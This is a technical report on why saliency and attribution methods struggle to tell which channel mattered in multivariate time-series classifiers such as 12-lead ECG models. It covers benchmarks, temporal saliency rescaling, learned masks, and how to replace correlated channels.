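# Explaining multivariate time-series classifiers: why several interacting channels are harder to explain than one signal

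## What a multivariate time-series classifier is and what explaining it means

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage between two points on the skin, sampled many times a second. A multivariate time series is several such sequences recorded together, and a multivariate time-series classifier is a program that assigns one label to the whole set. Typical tasks are detecting a heart condition from the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG), judging whether an athlete did an exercise correctly by tracking parts of the body, and telling an earthquake from background noise in a three-axis seismogram.

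Explaining such a classifier means working out which parts of a recording produced the label. With a single signal, this means finding which moments mattered. With several signals, it also means finding which signal mattered at each of those moments, and this causes most of the difficulty. In this report, "channel" means one of these signals, though papers also use "variable", "dimension", "feature" and "sensor".

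### The input and the saliency map

*Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) represents the input as a table $X$ with $d$ rows, one per channel, and $L$ columns, one per time point. Each cell $x_{i,t}$ holds the value of channel $i$ at time $t$. The usual explanation is a saliency map, a second table of the same shape. Each of its entries is an attribution, a number for how much the corresponding cell contributed to the classifier's output. Software normally draws the map as colours over the signals.

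One dataset holds ECGs with 12 channels (leads) of 450 points each, and the task is to decide whether the patient has a right bundle branch block, a fault in electrical conduction on the right side of the heart. A saliency map for one recording therefore has 12 × 450 = 5,400 entries. A single lead would give 450, which a reader could scan from left to right. A peak near point 200 would mean that something near point 200 mattered. In the full recording, the same peak does not show which leads carried the evidence, and 12 leads form 4,095 non-empty combinations.

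Some problems have far more than twelve channels. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) assembled the Multiverse archive, a public collection of 133 classification problems, in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*. It includes problems with two channels and one with 1,345. The task in the 1,345-channel problem is to identify the species of a duck or goose from audio, and a saliency map for one recording has 363,150 entries.

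### The classifiers

Multivariate time-series classifiers fall into several families, which differ in how early they combine the channels and whether they have usable gradients.

ROCKET slides thousands of short random filters (kernels) along the series. It keeps two numbers from each filter's output, the maximum and the share of positions where the output is positive, and feeds them all to a simple linear classifier. In the multivariate version, a kernel can span several channels, so a single feature may blend them. MiniRocket uses a nearly fixed set of kernels, runs much faster and keeps only the share of positive positions. That share usually stays the same when one input value changes very slightly, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and explanation methods that rely on derivatives don't work on it.

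Convolutional networks also slide filters along the series, but they learn the filters from labelled data and stack them in layers. ResNet and InceptionTime are the common examples, both adapted from image recognition. Some of these networks allow a class activation map, computed from the last convolutional layer, which shows which positions in the series raised a class's score.

Recurrent networks, the best known of which is the LSTM (long short-term memory), process the table one column at a time. At each step, the network combines the current values of all channels with an internal state carried over from earlier steps. Recurrent networks have become less common in new work. Middlehurst and colleagues counted 54 new classification algorithms from 2025, of which one was recurrent and 16 were transformers.

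Transformers compare positions through attention, which updates each position with a weighted average of the others, using weights that depend on the content. ConvTran, a transformer designed for multivariate series, adds an encoding of each point's position in time. Attention can need a lot of memory on long recordings.

The archive's own *Multiverse-core leaderboard* (2026), built on 31 August 2026, compares 23 methods on 52 datasets. It lists neither a recurrent network nor MiniRocket. A selection:

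| Classifier | Type | Mean accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | ensemble of four kinds of classifier | 0.791 | 7.64 |
| MultiRocket-Hydra | random kernels | 0.784 | 8.14 |
| ROCKET | random kernels | 0.769 | 10.58 |
| LITETime-MV | convolutional network | 0.751 | 10.92 |
| H-InceptionTime | convolutional network | 0.741 | 11.39 |
| ConvTran | transformer | 0.746 | 12.89 |
| Nearest neighbour with time warping | distance comparison | 0.671 | 17.82 |
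| Dummy | ignores the signals | 0.365 | 20.95 |

So the deep networks trail the random kernels by only a few points. The order at the top is not very firm either. In *In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features*, Cüppers and Vreeken (2026) fed random-kernel features to a pretrained model for tabular data. This method scored 0.795 on 71 Multiverse datasets and HIVE-COTE 2.0 scored 0.805, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dataset size also matters. On most datasets in the large-scale collection *MONSTER* (2025), ConvTran's error rate was broadly similar to that of Hydra (a relative of ROCKET) and H-InceptionTime.

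So far, pretrained models have not outperformed simple baselines. In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) froze two large models pretrained to forecast time series and used their internal states as features. These features did worse than the best simple baseline in 15 of 17 settings and tied in the other two.

Published accuracies for deep networks need to be read with care because they depend on the evaluation protocol. In *RTSM*, Tenzing, Tegon and colleagues (2026) compared 17 deep networks on the 30 older datasets from which the Multiverse archive grew, and their own network had the highest mean accuracy, 72.81%. The same network scored 80.82% under a looser protocol that used more training data and chose the settings using the test set.

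The choice of classifier affects which explanation methods can be used, because some need a differentiable network and others only need to run the classifier. The leading method in the table, HIVE-COTE 2.0, combines forests of decision trees with random kernels and other parts, so it can't be usefully differentiated. Serramazza and colleagues consider dependence on one type of model a drawback in a field where deep learning does not lead. That seems fair, although many of the channel-specific tools are built around networks.

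### How attribution methods fill in the map

$f(X)$ is the classifier's score for the class in question. The methods below all assign a number $A_{i,t}$ to each cell. These methods recur throughout the literature, and *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) compares all of them on multivariate series.

**Gradient.** The attribution is the derivative of the score with respect to the cell:

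$$A_{i,t} = \frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

The gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a cell's value. If the score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for a cell that determined the outcome.

**Integrated gradients.** This method starts from a reference input $B$ that should carry no information, for instance all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that the cell has travelled:

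$$A_{i,t} = (x_{i,t}-b_{i,t})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(B+\alpha(X-B)\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $f(X)-f(B)$, the difference between the scores of the recording and the reference. The entries of $B$ are replacement values, which stand in for parts of the input to simulate their absence. Papers often call these values a baseline.

**Ablation.** Here one replaces a cell outright and records the drop in the score:

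$$A_{i,t} = f(X) - f\big(X \text{ with } x_{i,t} \text{ replaced by } b_{i,t}\big)$$

This works for any classifier. It requires one extra run per cell, or 5,400 runs for the example ECG. Replacing a whole channel at a time reduces that to 12.

**Permutation.** The replacement comes from another recording $X'$, drawn at random from the same batch:

$$A_{i,t} = f(X) - f\big(X \text{ with } x_{i,t} \text{ replaced by } x'_{i,t}\big)$$

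Each replacement value is then one that occurred in that channel at that time, but it may never have occurred together with the values around it.

**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. The players here are parts of the input: cells, segments, channels or groups of channels. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ players, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's score when the players in $S$ keep their real values and all others take replacement values. The Shapley value of player $j$ is

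$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what player $j$ adds on joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have arrived before $j$ if the players arrive in random order. So $\phi_j$ is the player's average contribution over all orders. The values of all players add up to the score of the recording minus the score with everything replaced.

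**Shapley value sampling.** The exact sum runs over every subset. Twelve channels have 4,096 subsets, which is manageable. For 5,400 cells the number of subsets has 1,626 digits. The sampling method draws $M$ random orders instead and averages:

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[v(P_m\cup\{j\})-v(P_m)\big]$$

where $P_m$ is the set of players that come before $j$ in the $m$-th order. Working through one order takes one run per player plus one at the start, so 13 runs for channels and 5,401 for cells.

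These methods can disagree even on a toy model. The model here has two channels, $a$ and $b$, with one time point each, and its score is $f = 2a + 4ab$. The recording being explained has $a=1$ and $b=2$, so its score is 10. Replacement values are zero, and permutation takes its values from another recording with $a=0.5$ and $b=1$.

| Method | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
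| Gradient | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Ablation | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Permutation | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The term $4ab$ contributes 8 points to the score and becomes zero if either channel is removed. Ablation credits all 8 points to each channel, so its credits add up to 18 for a score of 10. The Shapley value splits the 8 points equally between the channels. Integrated gradients does the same here because the function is so simple, but the two methods can differ on a real network. All five rows are calculated correctly, but they measure slightly different things.

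The word "importance" has a further ambiguity, which Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) demonstrate with a simulation in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They trained a model on 20 features of pure noise to predict a target that was also noise. The model overfitted and so relied on many of the features. Shapley values showed that reliance. Permutation importance rated every feature as irrelevant, because this version of the method shuffles a feature across the test set and measures the increase in the model's error, and no feature was helping the model predict anything. (The permutation formula above tracks the score for one recording, so "permutation importance" can refer to two different quantities.) Someone auditing a classifier usually wants to know what the model relied on, while someone studying heart disease wants to know what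 is informative about the heart, which a saliency map can show only if the model has learned the right thing.

### Why people cannot check the map by eye

If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the saliency map highlights the dog, anyone can see that the map is at least reasonable. Ismail and colleagues point out that multivariate time series do not allow this check, because people cannot pick out the meaningful part of a set of curves the way they pick out an object in a picture or a telling word in a sentence. Few people could look at eight traces of wrist, elbow, shoulder and hip height and identify the one that shows a lift was done badly. Serramazza and colleagues show two attribution methods producing very different maps for the same repetition of this exercise, and a viewer cannot tell from the curves which map to believe.

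ECGs are a partial exception, since cardiologists have written down what to look for. A right bundle branch block, for example, shows up as an "M" shape in leads V1 and V2, within the tall spike of each heartbeat (the QRS complex). *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) used such guidelines to test 13 gradient-based methods. For right bundle branch block, integrated gradients placed 96.2% of its attribution inside the region that the guidelines mark, against 31.9% for random attributions. For reduced blood supply to the heart, where the evidence lies in a flat, low stretch of the heartbeat, it placed only 29.0% in the marked region, less than the 38.1% for random attributions. The method was probably largely following the signal's amplitude, with which its attributions had a mean rank correlation of 0.69. Maps that look right to a cardiologist for one condition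 are therefore not enough reason to trust the method on others.

Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured agreement with the guidelines, not faithfulness to the model, which can use evidence that no guideline mentions. Their marked regions also cover stretches of time across all leads, so a map could get a perfect score on this test while highlighting only the wrong lead.

Researchers therefore use other checks. They plant the class signal in synthetic data, so they know which cells an explanation should highlight, or they run perturbation tests, in which they corrupt the highest-ranked cells and measure how far the classifier's performance falls.

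### Three separate difficulties

When Ismail and colleagues planted a signal in a few channels at known times, many attribution maps marked the correct time steps but highlighted nearly every channel within them. The background of each channel had been generated independently, so the channels without the signal were not correlated with those that had it. The error came from the network, the attribution method or the combination of the two.

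Correlation between channels is a property of the data. Two channels are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. In a standard ECG, lead III equals lead II minus lead I at every instant, so any two of them determine the third. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes two consequences of correlation. Correlated inputs share information, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes to a prediction, and shuffling only one of them breaks the correlation and produces combinations of values that were absent from the training data.

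Two channels interact in a model when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Serramazza and colleagues use a synthetic task with such an interaction, where two channels each contain a wave and the label depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold. The same wave in one channel can therefore go with either label.

It is easy to confuse correlation with interaction, since both are ways for channels to "go together", but each can occur without the other. For two channels with values $a$ and $b$ and replacement values $a_0$ and $b_0$, one can measure the interaction directly:

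$$I = f(a,b) - f(a,b_0) - f(a_0,b) + f(a_0,b_0)$$

For the toy score $2a+4ab$, this gives $10-2-0+0=8$, the contribution of the product term. The calculation uses only the model, so the result is the same whether or not $a$ and $b$ are related in real recordings.

If the model is instead $2a+4b$, the interaction is zero, because each channel adds its part regardless of the other. But if $b$ is exactly twice $a$ in every real recording, the model $10a$, which ignores $b$, gives the same output as $2a+4b$ on all of them. For the recording with $a=1$ and $b=2$, ablation with zeros gives $b$ a credit of 8 under $2a+4b$ and 0 under $10a$. The two models differ only on inputs where $b$ is not twice $a$, and ablation creates such inputs, such as $a=1$ with $b=0$.

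Molnar and colleagues treat feature dependence and interaction as separate pitfalls, but they add that interaction in the model makes the problems caused by dependence worse. When channels depend on each other, replacing one of them creates inputs in regions with little or no training data, and this is more likely to mislead if the model also relies on interactions. Many real classifiers, including the ECG classifier, probably face both conditions.

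## Checking whether an explanation can tell one channel from another

Ismail and colleagues built 70 synthetic datasets with planted class signals to measure how well attribution methods find both the right channels and the right moments.

### The benchmark

Each recording has 50 channels and 50 time steps, so its saliency map has 2,500 entries. Ismail and colleagues generated every channel separately from one of seven random processes, ranging from Gaussian noise to noisy sine waves. They then chose a region of the channel-by-time grid, the "box", and in most designs added 1 to every cell inside it for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The cells in the box form the ground-truth map. Combining ten box designs with the seven processes gives the 70 datasets.

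| Design | Where the signal sits | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Box | A block in a fixed place | Normal (over 35% of cells), small (under 10%) |
| Moving Box | A block whose place changes with each recording | Normal, small |
| Rare Time | Most channels, for a short time (under 5% of cells) | Fixed, moving |
| Rare Feature | A few channels, for most of the time (under 5% of cells) | Fixed, moving |
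| Positional | The class depends on where the signal is, not on its value | By time, by channel |

They trained four kinds of network on these data: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention mechanism, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, whose filters slide along the time axis. They report results only for networks that classified more than 95% of recordings correctly. They then used ten attribution methods to produce maps for each network. Besides the methods described above, the ten included SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. A random ranking of cells served as a control.

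To score a map, Ismail and colleagues took the highest-ranked cells until these held a given share of the total attribution, and repeated this for shares from 0 to 100%. Let $H$ be the cells taken, $G$ the planted cells and $A_c$ the attribution of cell $c$. Precision and recall are then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{c \in H\cap G} A_c}{\sum_{c \in H} A_c}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{c \in H\cap G} A_c}{\sum_{c \in G} A_c}$$

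Precision is the share of the selected attribution that lies on planted cells. Recall is the share of the planted cells' attribution that the selection includes. Because both formulas weight cells by attribution, recall can be high even when the selection misses most of the planted cells. If one of ten planted cells has an attribution of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.01 each, selecting only that one cell gives a recall of 91%.

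They also scored time steps and channels separately. A time step counts as informative if any channel carries the signal at that step, and a channel counts as informative if it carries the signal at any step.

### Right moments, wrong channels

The maps scored higher on the time axis than on the channel axis. Within an informative time step, they highlighted nearly every channel, so recall over channels was very high and precision very low. On Rare Feature, where only a few channels carry the signal, many combinations of network and method failed to pick out those channels. On Rare Time, the maps found the correct steps but did not separate the channels within them. This error is milder because most channels carry the signal in those steps.

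The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of attribution method did. For the LSTM, masking the cells that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as masking cells at random.

The empty channels had independent backgrounds, so correlation cannot explain why the maps highlighted them. Only the channels inside the box are correlated, because they share the class shift. With Gaussian noise and equally common classes, two planted cells have a correlation of 0.5 across the whole dataset. Real sensors are often correlated, which can only add to the problem.

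Some missed cells may not be errors. A box with more than 875 planted cells holds far more evidence than a network needs, so a faithful map may leave many of them out. High attribution outside the box is more likely to be an error, although the network may have responded to noise there, in which case the map is still faithful.

Ismail and colleagues then treated the whole table as an image and gave it to an ordinary convolutional network, whose filters move along both axes. The maps now separated planted cells from their neighbours. In another comparison, they used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and treated one axis of each image as time. They gave the same 784 pixel values to temporal convolutional networks as one channel of 784 steps, two channels of 392 or 28 channels of 28. The maps were readable for one channel but harder to interpret for two or 28.

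This control is limited because the image network differs from the temporal one in more than the layout of its input, and because the comparison of one, two and 28 channels rests on a few example maps. Ismail and colleagues also warn against treating time series as images, because this often lowers accuracy. Still, the same attribution methods worked when the network had no separate channel axis, so the methods alone can't explain the failure.

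### What might cause it

Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical cause open. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) suggested that most attribution methods fail on recurrent networks because they are "static", meaning that they treat each time step as a separate input and ignore its context. This explanation does not fit the control results very well. The methods were just as static on the single series and the image, where they gave good maps. Ignoring temporal context should also make important time steps at least as hard to identify as important channels.

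Crabbé and van der Schaar's own experiments suggest that the problem lies in the trained network instead. In one test, they replaced the network with a formula that adds up the squares of a few of the 50 channels at each time step. Ablation, permutation, integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling all had a precision of 0.99 or 1.00, so these methods give a channel almost no credit when the model ignores it.

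A short calculation shows how a trained network could blur its channels. In a temporal convolutional network, each filter normally covers all channels at once. If the filters are one step wide, the first layer computes $h_{k,t}=\sum_i W_{k,i}\,x_{i,t}$ for filter $k$, and the gradient for a cell is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \sum_k W_{k,i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{k,t}}$$

Channel $i$ enters the calculation only through the weights $W_{k,i}$, which are the same for every recording and time step. If the signal can appear in any channel, the network must have non-zero weights for all of them. Nearly every channel therefore gets a large gradient at a time step where the score is sensitive, whether or not it carries the signal in that recording. An image network's filters cover only a few neighbouring channels at a time, and a single series has no channels to mix, so the calculation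 agrees with the control.

This explanation is only partial, because it covers gradients but methods that replace cells also did badly. It also does not explain why a network would fail to learn to ignore the empty channels when the box never moves. No experiment in the learned-mask papers discussed below settles the question.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues proposed a fix, temporal saliency rescaling, that works with any attribution method. Because saliency maps are better at identifying important time steps than important channels, the method scores the time steps first and then scores the channels within the highest-scoring steps. Each score measures how much the whole saliency map changes when that part of the input is set to zero.

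This example of the procedure uses a model whose input has three channels and four time steps. The model's score is $f=\tfrac12\sum_t s_t^2$, where $s_t$ is the sum of the three channels at step $t$. The signal is the value 4 in channel $b$ at step 3.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel $b$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel $c$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
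| Sum $s_t$ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The gradient for a cell at step $t$ is $s_t$ in every channel, so the saliency map has three identical rows of 1, 1, 4, 1. The map shows that step 3 mattered, but not that the signal was in $b$.

1. **Score the steps.** Set all three channels to zero at one step, recompute the map and add up the absolute changes. At step 3, three entries fall from 4 to 0, a total change of 12. The other steps score 3 each.
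2. **Drop the weak steps.** With a threshold of 5, only step 3 remains, and every cell at the other steps gets a final score of zero.
3. **Score the channels.** At step 3, set one channel at a time to zero. Without $a$ the sum falls from 4 to 3, so three entries change by 1, a total of 3. Without $b$ the sum falls to 0, and the total is 12. Without $c$ the sum rises to 5, and the total is 3.
4. **Multiply.** The final scores at step 3 are 12 × 3 = 36 for $a$, 12 × 12 = 144 for $b$ and 36 for $c$.

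The planted cell now holds 67% of the attribution, up from 19% (4/21) in the original map. In this small model, which is simpler than a real network, multiplying the gradient by the cell's value would have ranked the channels at step 3 the same way with almost no extra computation. Rescaling fails on a model whose gradient is the same everywhere, such as a linear one, because the gradient map never changes and every score is zero.

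For $T$ time steps and $N$ channels, the procedure needs about $T + T(1-\alpha)N$ extra saliency maps, where $\alpha$ is the share of time steps that it drops. With 50 channels, 50 steps and 90% of the steps dropped, that is 300 maps. The ECG, with 12 leads and 450 steps, needs 990 maps at the same drop rate, or 5,850 if no steps are dropped. Ismail and colleagues also describe a version that needs only $T+N$ maps, or 462 for the ECG. It scores each whole channel once and each whole time step once, then multiplies the two scores. But if lead I matters early and lead V1 matters late, multiplying also gives high scores to lead I late and lead V1 early.

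The area under the precision-recall curve for the temporal convolutional network was as follows:

| Method | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling clearly improved the gradient, but the improvement over DeepSHAP is smaller and the scores are still low. A random ranking scores roughly the share of planted cells, which is over 0.35 in a normal-sized box. The scores also combine both axes, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better separation of channels. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both add random noise to the input, probably because their maps change from run to run even when the input stays the same.

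### Learned masks

Most newer methods built for time series instead learn the saliency map by optimisation. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) write in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* that masking methods currently dominate the field and that learned masks have been the more successful kind.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, starts with a mask of the same shape as the input, with a number $m_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1 for each cell. The mask mixes each cell with a replacement value $\mu_{i,t}$, for instance the average of the same channel over nearby steps:

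$$x'_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,x_{i,t} + (1-m_{i,t})\,\mu_{i,t}$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to minimise three terms. The first measures how far the classifier's output moves from the original. The second pushes a chosen fraction of the mask towards 1 and the rest towards 0, and the third penalises jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps of a channel. The user can repeat this with different fractions and keep the smallest fraction that still preserves the output.

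Limiting the mask's size should discourage marking 50 channels when three would do. But the smoothness term applies only along the time axis, and no term compares one channel with another.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a synthetic task called State, which has three channels and 200 steps. At each step a hidden state decides which of two channels determines the label, and the third channel never matters. Exactly one cell per step is therefore relevant, so a map that marks all channels equally has a precision of one third. Two later papers repeated the test. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, introduced ExtrMask, which also learns the replacement values. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, introduced ContraLSP, which learns replacements that resemble dissimilar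 recordings. Each entry below gives precision, then recall, averaged over thresholds:

| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.79 |
| ExtrMask | | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.77 |
| ContraLSP | | | 0.90 / 0.81 |

The three runs give very different results. Of all the methods tested, Dynamask has the highest precision in the first run and the lowest in the last, where it scores about as well as a map that marks every channel. So the State test does not reliably rank Dynamask against integrated gradients.

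Part of the disagreement probably comes from how these papers compute the scores. They select every cell whose attribution exceeds a threshold, then average the precision and recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The result depends on the scale of the attributions as well as their ranking. If two planted cells have attributions of 1.0 and 0.2 and all others have 0.1, the averaged recall is 0.6. If the second planted cell has 0.9 instead, the ranking is the same but the recall rises to 0.95. Masks that optimisation has pushed towards 0 and 1 therefore have an advantage on recall. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the ranking, and by that measure the two methods were much closer in Crabbé and van der Schaar's own run, with 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients. Frehr and colleagues also use ranking-based scores instead of threshold averages when few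 parts of the input are relevant.

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, published in 2023 by Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, introduced a method called TimeX and included a better test of channel separation. They planted two short trends, each rising or falling, in recordings of 200 steps, and the class depends on which trends occur. One version has a single channel. The other has four, with the trends in randomly chosen channels, so a map must mark the right channel as well as the right time. In a further dataset, LowVar, one of two channels contains an unusually quiet stretch, and the class depends on which channel that is and on the average level of the stretch. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for a transformer. The last row is the expected score of a map that marks exactly the right steps but marks every channel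 equally.

| Method | Trends, 1 channel | Trends, 4 channels | LowVar, 2 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| Gradient after saliency-guided training | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 |
| Dynamask | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 |
| Right steps, all channels | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

With four channels, integrated gradients and Dynamask score only a little above 0.25, so they may have separated the channels weakly or not at all. TimeX could not have reached 0.688 without separating them. On LowVar, integrated gradients does as well as TimeX, so older methods don't always fail. The second row also supports the view that the quality of an explanation depends on the network. After saliency-guided training, which hides inputs with low gradients while the network learns, a plain gradient gives a better four-channel map than integrated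 gradients does on a normally trained network.

Unlike Dynamask, TimeX trains a second network to produce masks for all recordings, together with a copy of the classifier's encoder that learns to work on masked input. Training rewards agreement with the original classifier on the predicted labels and on which recordings are represented as similar. Both kinds of agreement are necessary, since either one alone gave a score below 0.08 on the four-channel task. Using a copy avoids feeding unfamiliar masked inputs to the original classifier. But because the mask is fitted to the copy, the explanation can be wrong about the original classifier if the two rely on different channels.

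Later methods have improved the scores further. *TimeX++* (2024) revises TimeX to limit how much information the mask lets through. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ and improves on the strongest earlier method by 10.33% on the four-channel task and 8.91% on LowVar. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) changes the objective so that the selected cells should be necessary for the prediction as well as sufficient. This matters when two channels carry the same information, because a small sufficient mask can keep either one and drop the other, which makes the dropped channel look irrelevant.

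The best learned masks do separate channels better on comparable synthetic data, but the evidence comes from datasets with only two and four channels. On clinical data, *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) shows Dynamask and ExtrMask attributions rising as organ failure approaches. The timing is plausible, but without a ground truth we can't tell whether the masks chose the right measurements. *TIMING* (2025) points out that learned masks also lack a sign, meaning they show that a cell mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the score. Some recent methods, such as the classifier TimeSliver (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), accept several channels but score only time points.

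### A test with one planted channel

Anyone with a classifier and an attribution method can check this directly. Take background recordings with $d$ channels and $L$ steps, either noise or real recordings without their labels, and assign each one to a class at random. In each recording, pick a random channel $c$ and a random window $W$ of $w$ steps. Add a short pattern there for one class and the same pattern upside down for the other. Then train the classifier on these recordings, check that it is accurate on new ones, and compute the saliency maps. Two numbers summarise a map:

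$$P_{\text{time}} = \frac{\sum_{t\in W}\sum_i |A_{i,t}|}{\sum_t\sum_i |A_{i,t}|}, \qquad P_{\text{channel}} = \frac{\sum_{t\in W} |A_{c,t}|}{\sum_{t\in W}\sum_i |A_{i,t}|}$$

Time precision is the share of all attribution that falls in the right window. Channel precision is the share of the attribution within that window that falls on the right channel. A map that spreads its attribution evenly has a time precision of $w/L$ and a channel precision of $1/d$. In the three-channel example above, the gradient map has a time precision of 57% and a channel precision of 33%, the same channel precision as an even spread. Rescaling raises them to 100% and 67%.

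The time and channel scores should be kept separate. With 12 leads, 450 steps and a window of 45, spreading attribution evenly gives 10% for time and 8.3% for channels. A map that scores 80% for time and 10% for channels hardly distinguishes the leads, yet it puts 8% of its attribution on the planted cells, almost ten times the even-spread value of 0.83%.

The planted channel should vary between recordings, since otherwise the network can learn to ignore the other channels, which makes the test easier. The result applies to that type of network combined with that attribution method, not specifically to the classifier in use, which has different weights. If the backgrounds are real recordings, the test is worth repeating with each channel taken from a different recording, which breaks the correlation between channels. If channel precision then rises, correlation was part of the problem; if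 it stays near $1/d$, the cause is the network or the attribution method.

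## Deciding what replaces a channel when channels are correlated

A classifier trained on 12 ECG leads cannot run on 11, because it expects a full table of values. Ablation and Shapley methods therefore have to replace a removed channel's values with others, and the resulting score depends on the replacement values as well as on which channels were removed. Training a separate classifier for every combination of leads would avoid this, but it would take 4,095 classifiers, only one of which is the classifier being explained.

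### Recordings that no set of sensors would produce

Most methods fill in a channel without taking the others into account, which can break fixed relations between channels. In an ECG, for example, lead III equals lead II minus lead I. Suppose that at one instant lead I reads 0.5 millivolts, lead II 1.2 and lead III 0.7. If an ablation sets lead I to zero and keeps the other two, the relation fails because 1.2 − 0 is not 0.7, and no heart could produce these three readings together. Replacing lead I with another patient's also breaks the relation, unless that patient's lead I happens to read 0.5 at the same instant.

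Motion data have similar constraints. The forearm keeps the wrist and elbow a fixed distance apart, so replacing the wrist's path with one from another repetition of the exercise may make the forearm appear to stretch and shrink.

Weaker correlations cause the same problem to a lesser degree. For example, two sensors might have normally distributed readings, standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. When sensor 2 reads 2, sensor 1 reads 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=0.44$. Setting sensor 1 to zero puts it about four standard deviations below that average. There is almost no training data there, so the classifier could output anything.

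### What to put in the gap

| Replacement | What stays realistic | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Often nothing | Zero can be an extreme value, such as a heart rate of 0 |
| Channel mean | The average level | The channel becomes a flat line |
| Random noise | The average level and the spread | The channel loses its pattern over time |
| Same channel from another recording | The channel taken by itself | It does not match the channels that stay |
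| Values predicted from the other channels | The match with the channels that stay | It needs a second model, whose errors enter the explanation |

If the data are standardised, replacing a channel with zeros is the same as replacing it with its mean. This replacement is not neutral for every classifier. Suppose a classifier detects machine faults from the average squared value of a vibration signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Replacing the signal with its mean gives an average squared value of 0, as if the machine were switched off, while a typical recording gives about 1. Averaging the classifier's score over many replacement recordings avoids this problem but requires more runs of the classifier.

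When channels are fully redundant, replacing one with the value predicted from the others changes nothing. In the ECG example, predicting lead I from leads II and III gives exactly 0.5, its original value, so the classifier's score does not change. The same is true of the other two leads, so ablation with predicted values gives all three zero credit, even if the classifier uses only these leads.

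### Marginal and conditional value functions

Shapley methods need a score $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of channels that keep their real values. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a software package for Shapley values, set out the two standard definitions. Let $x_S$ be the real values of the channels in $S$, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be random values for the remaining channels. The marginal value function is

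$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

This method draws the missing channels from their usual distribution, regardless of the values in the kept channels. One estimates the classifier's expected score by copying the missing channels from many other recordings, running the classifier each time and averaging the results. If all the missing channels come from the same recording each time, they remain consistent with one another but not with the kept channels.

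The conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

The conditional version fills in the missing channels using their distribution in recordings where the kept channels have the values $x_S$, so the completed recording stays realistic. Some papers call this version "observational" and the marginal version "interventional".

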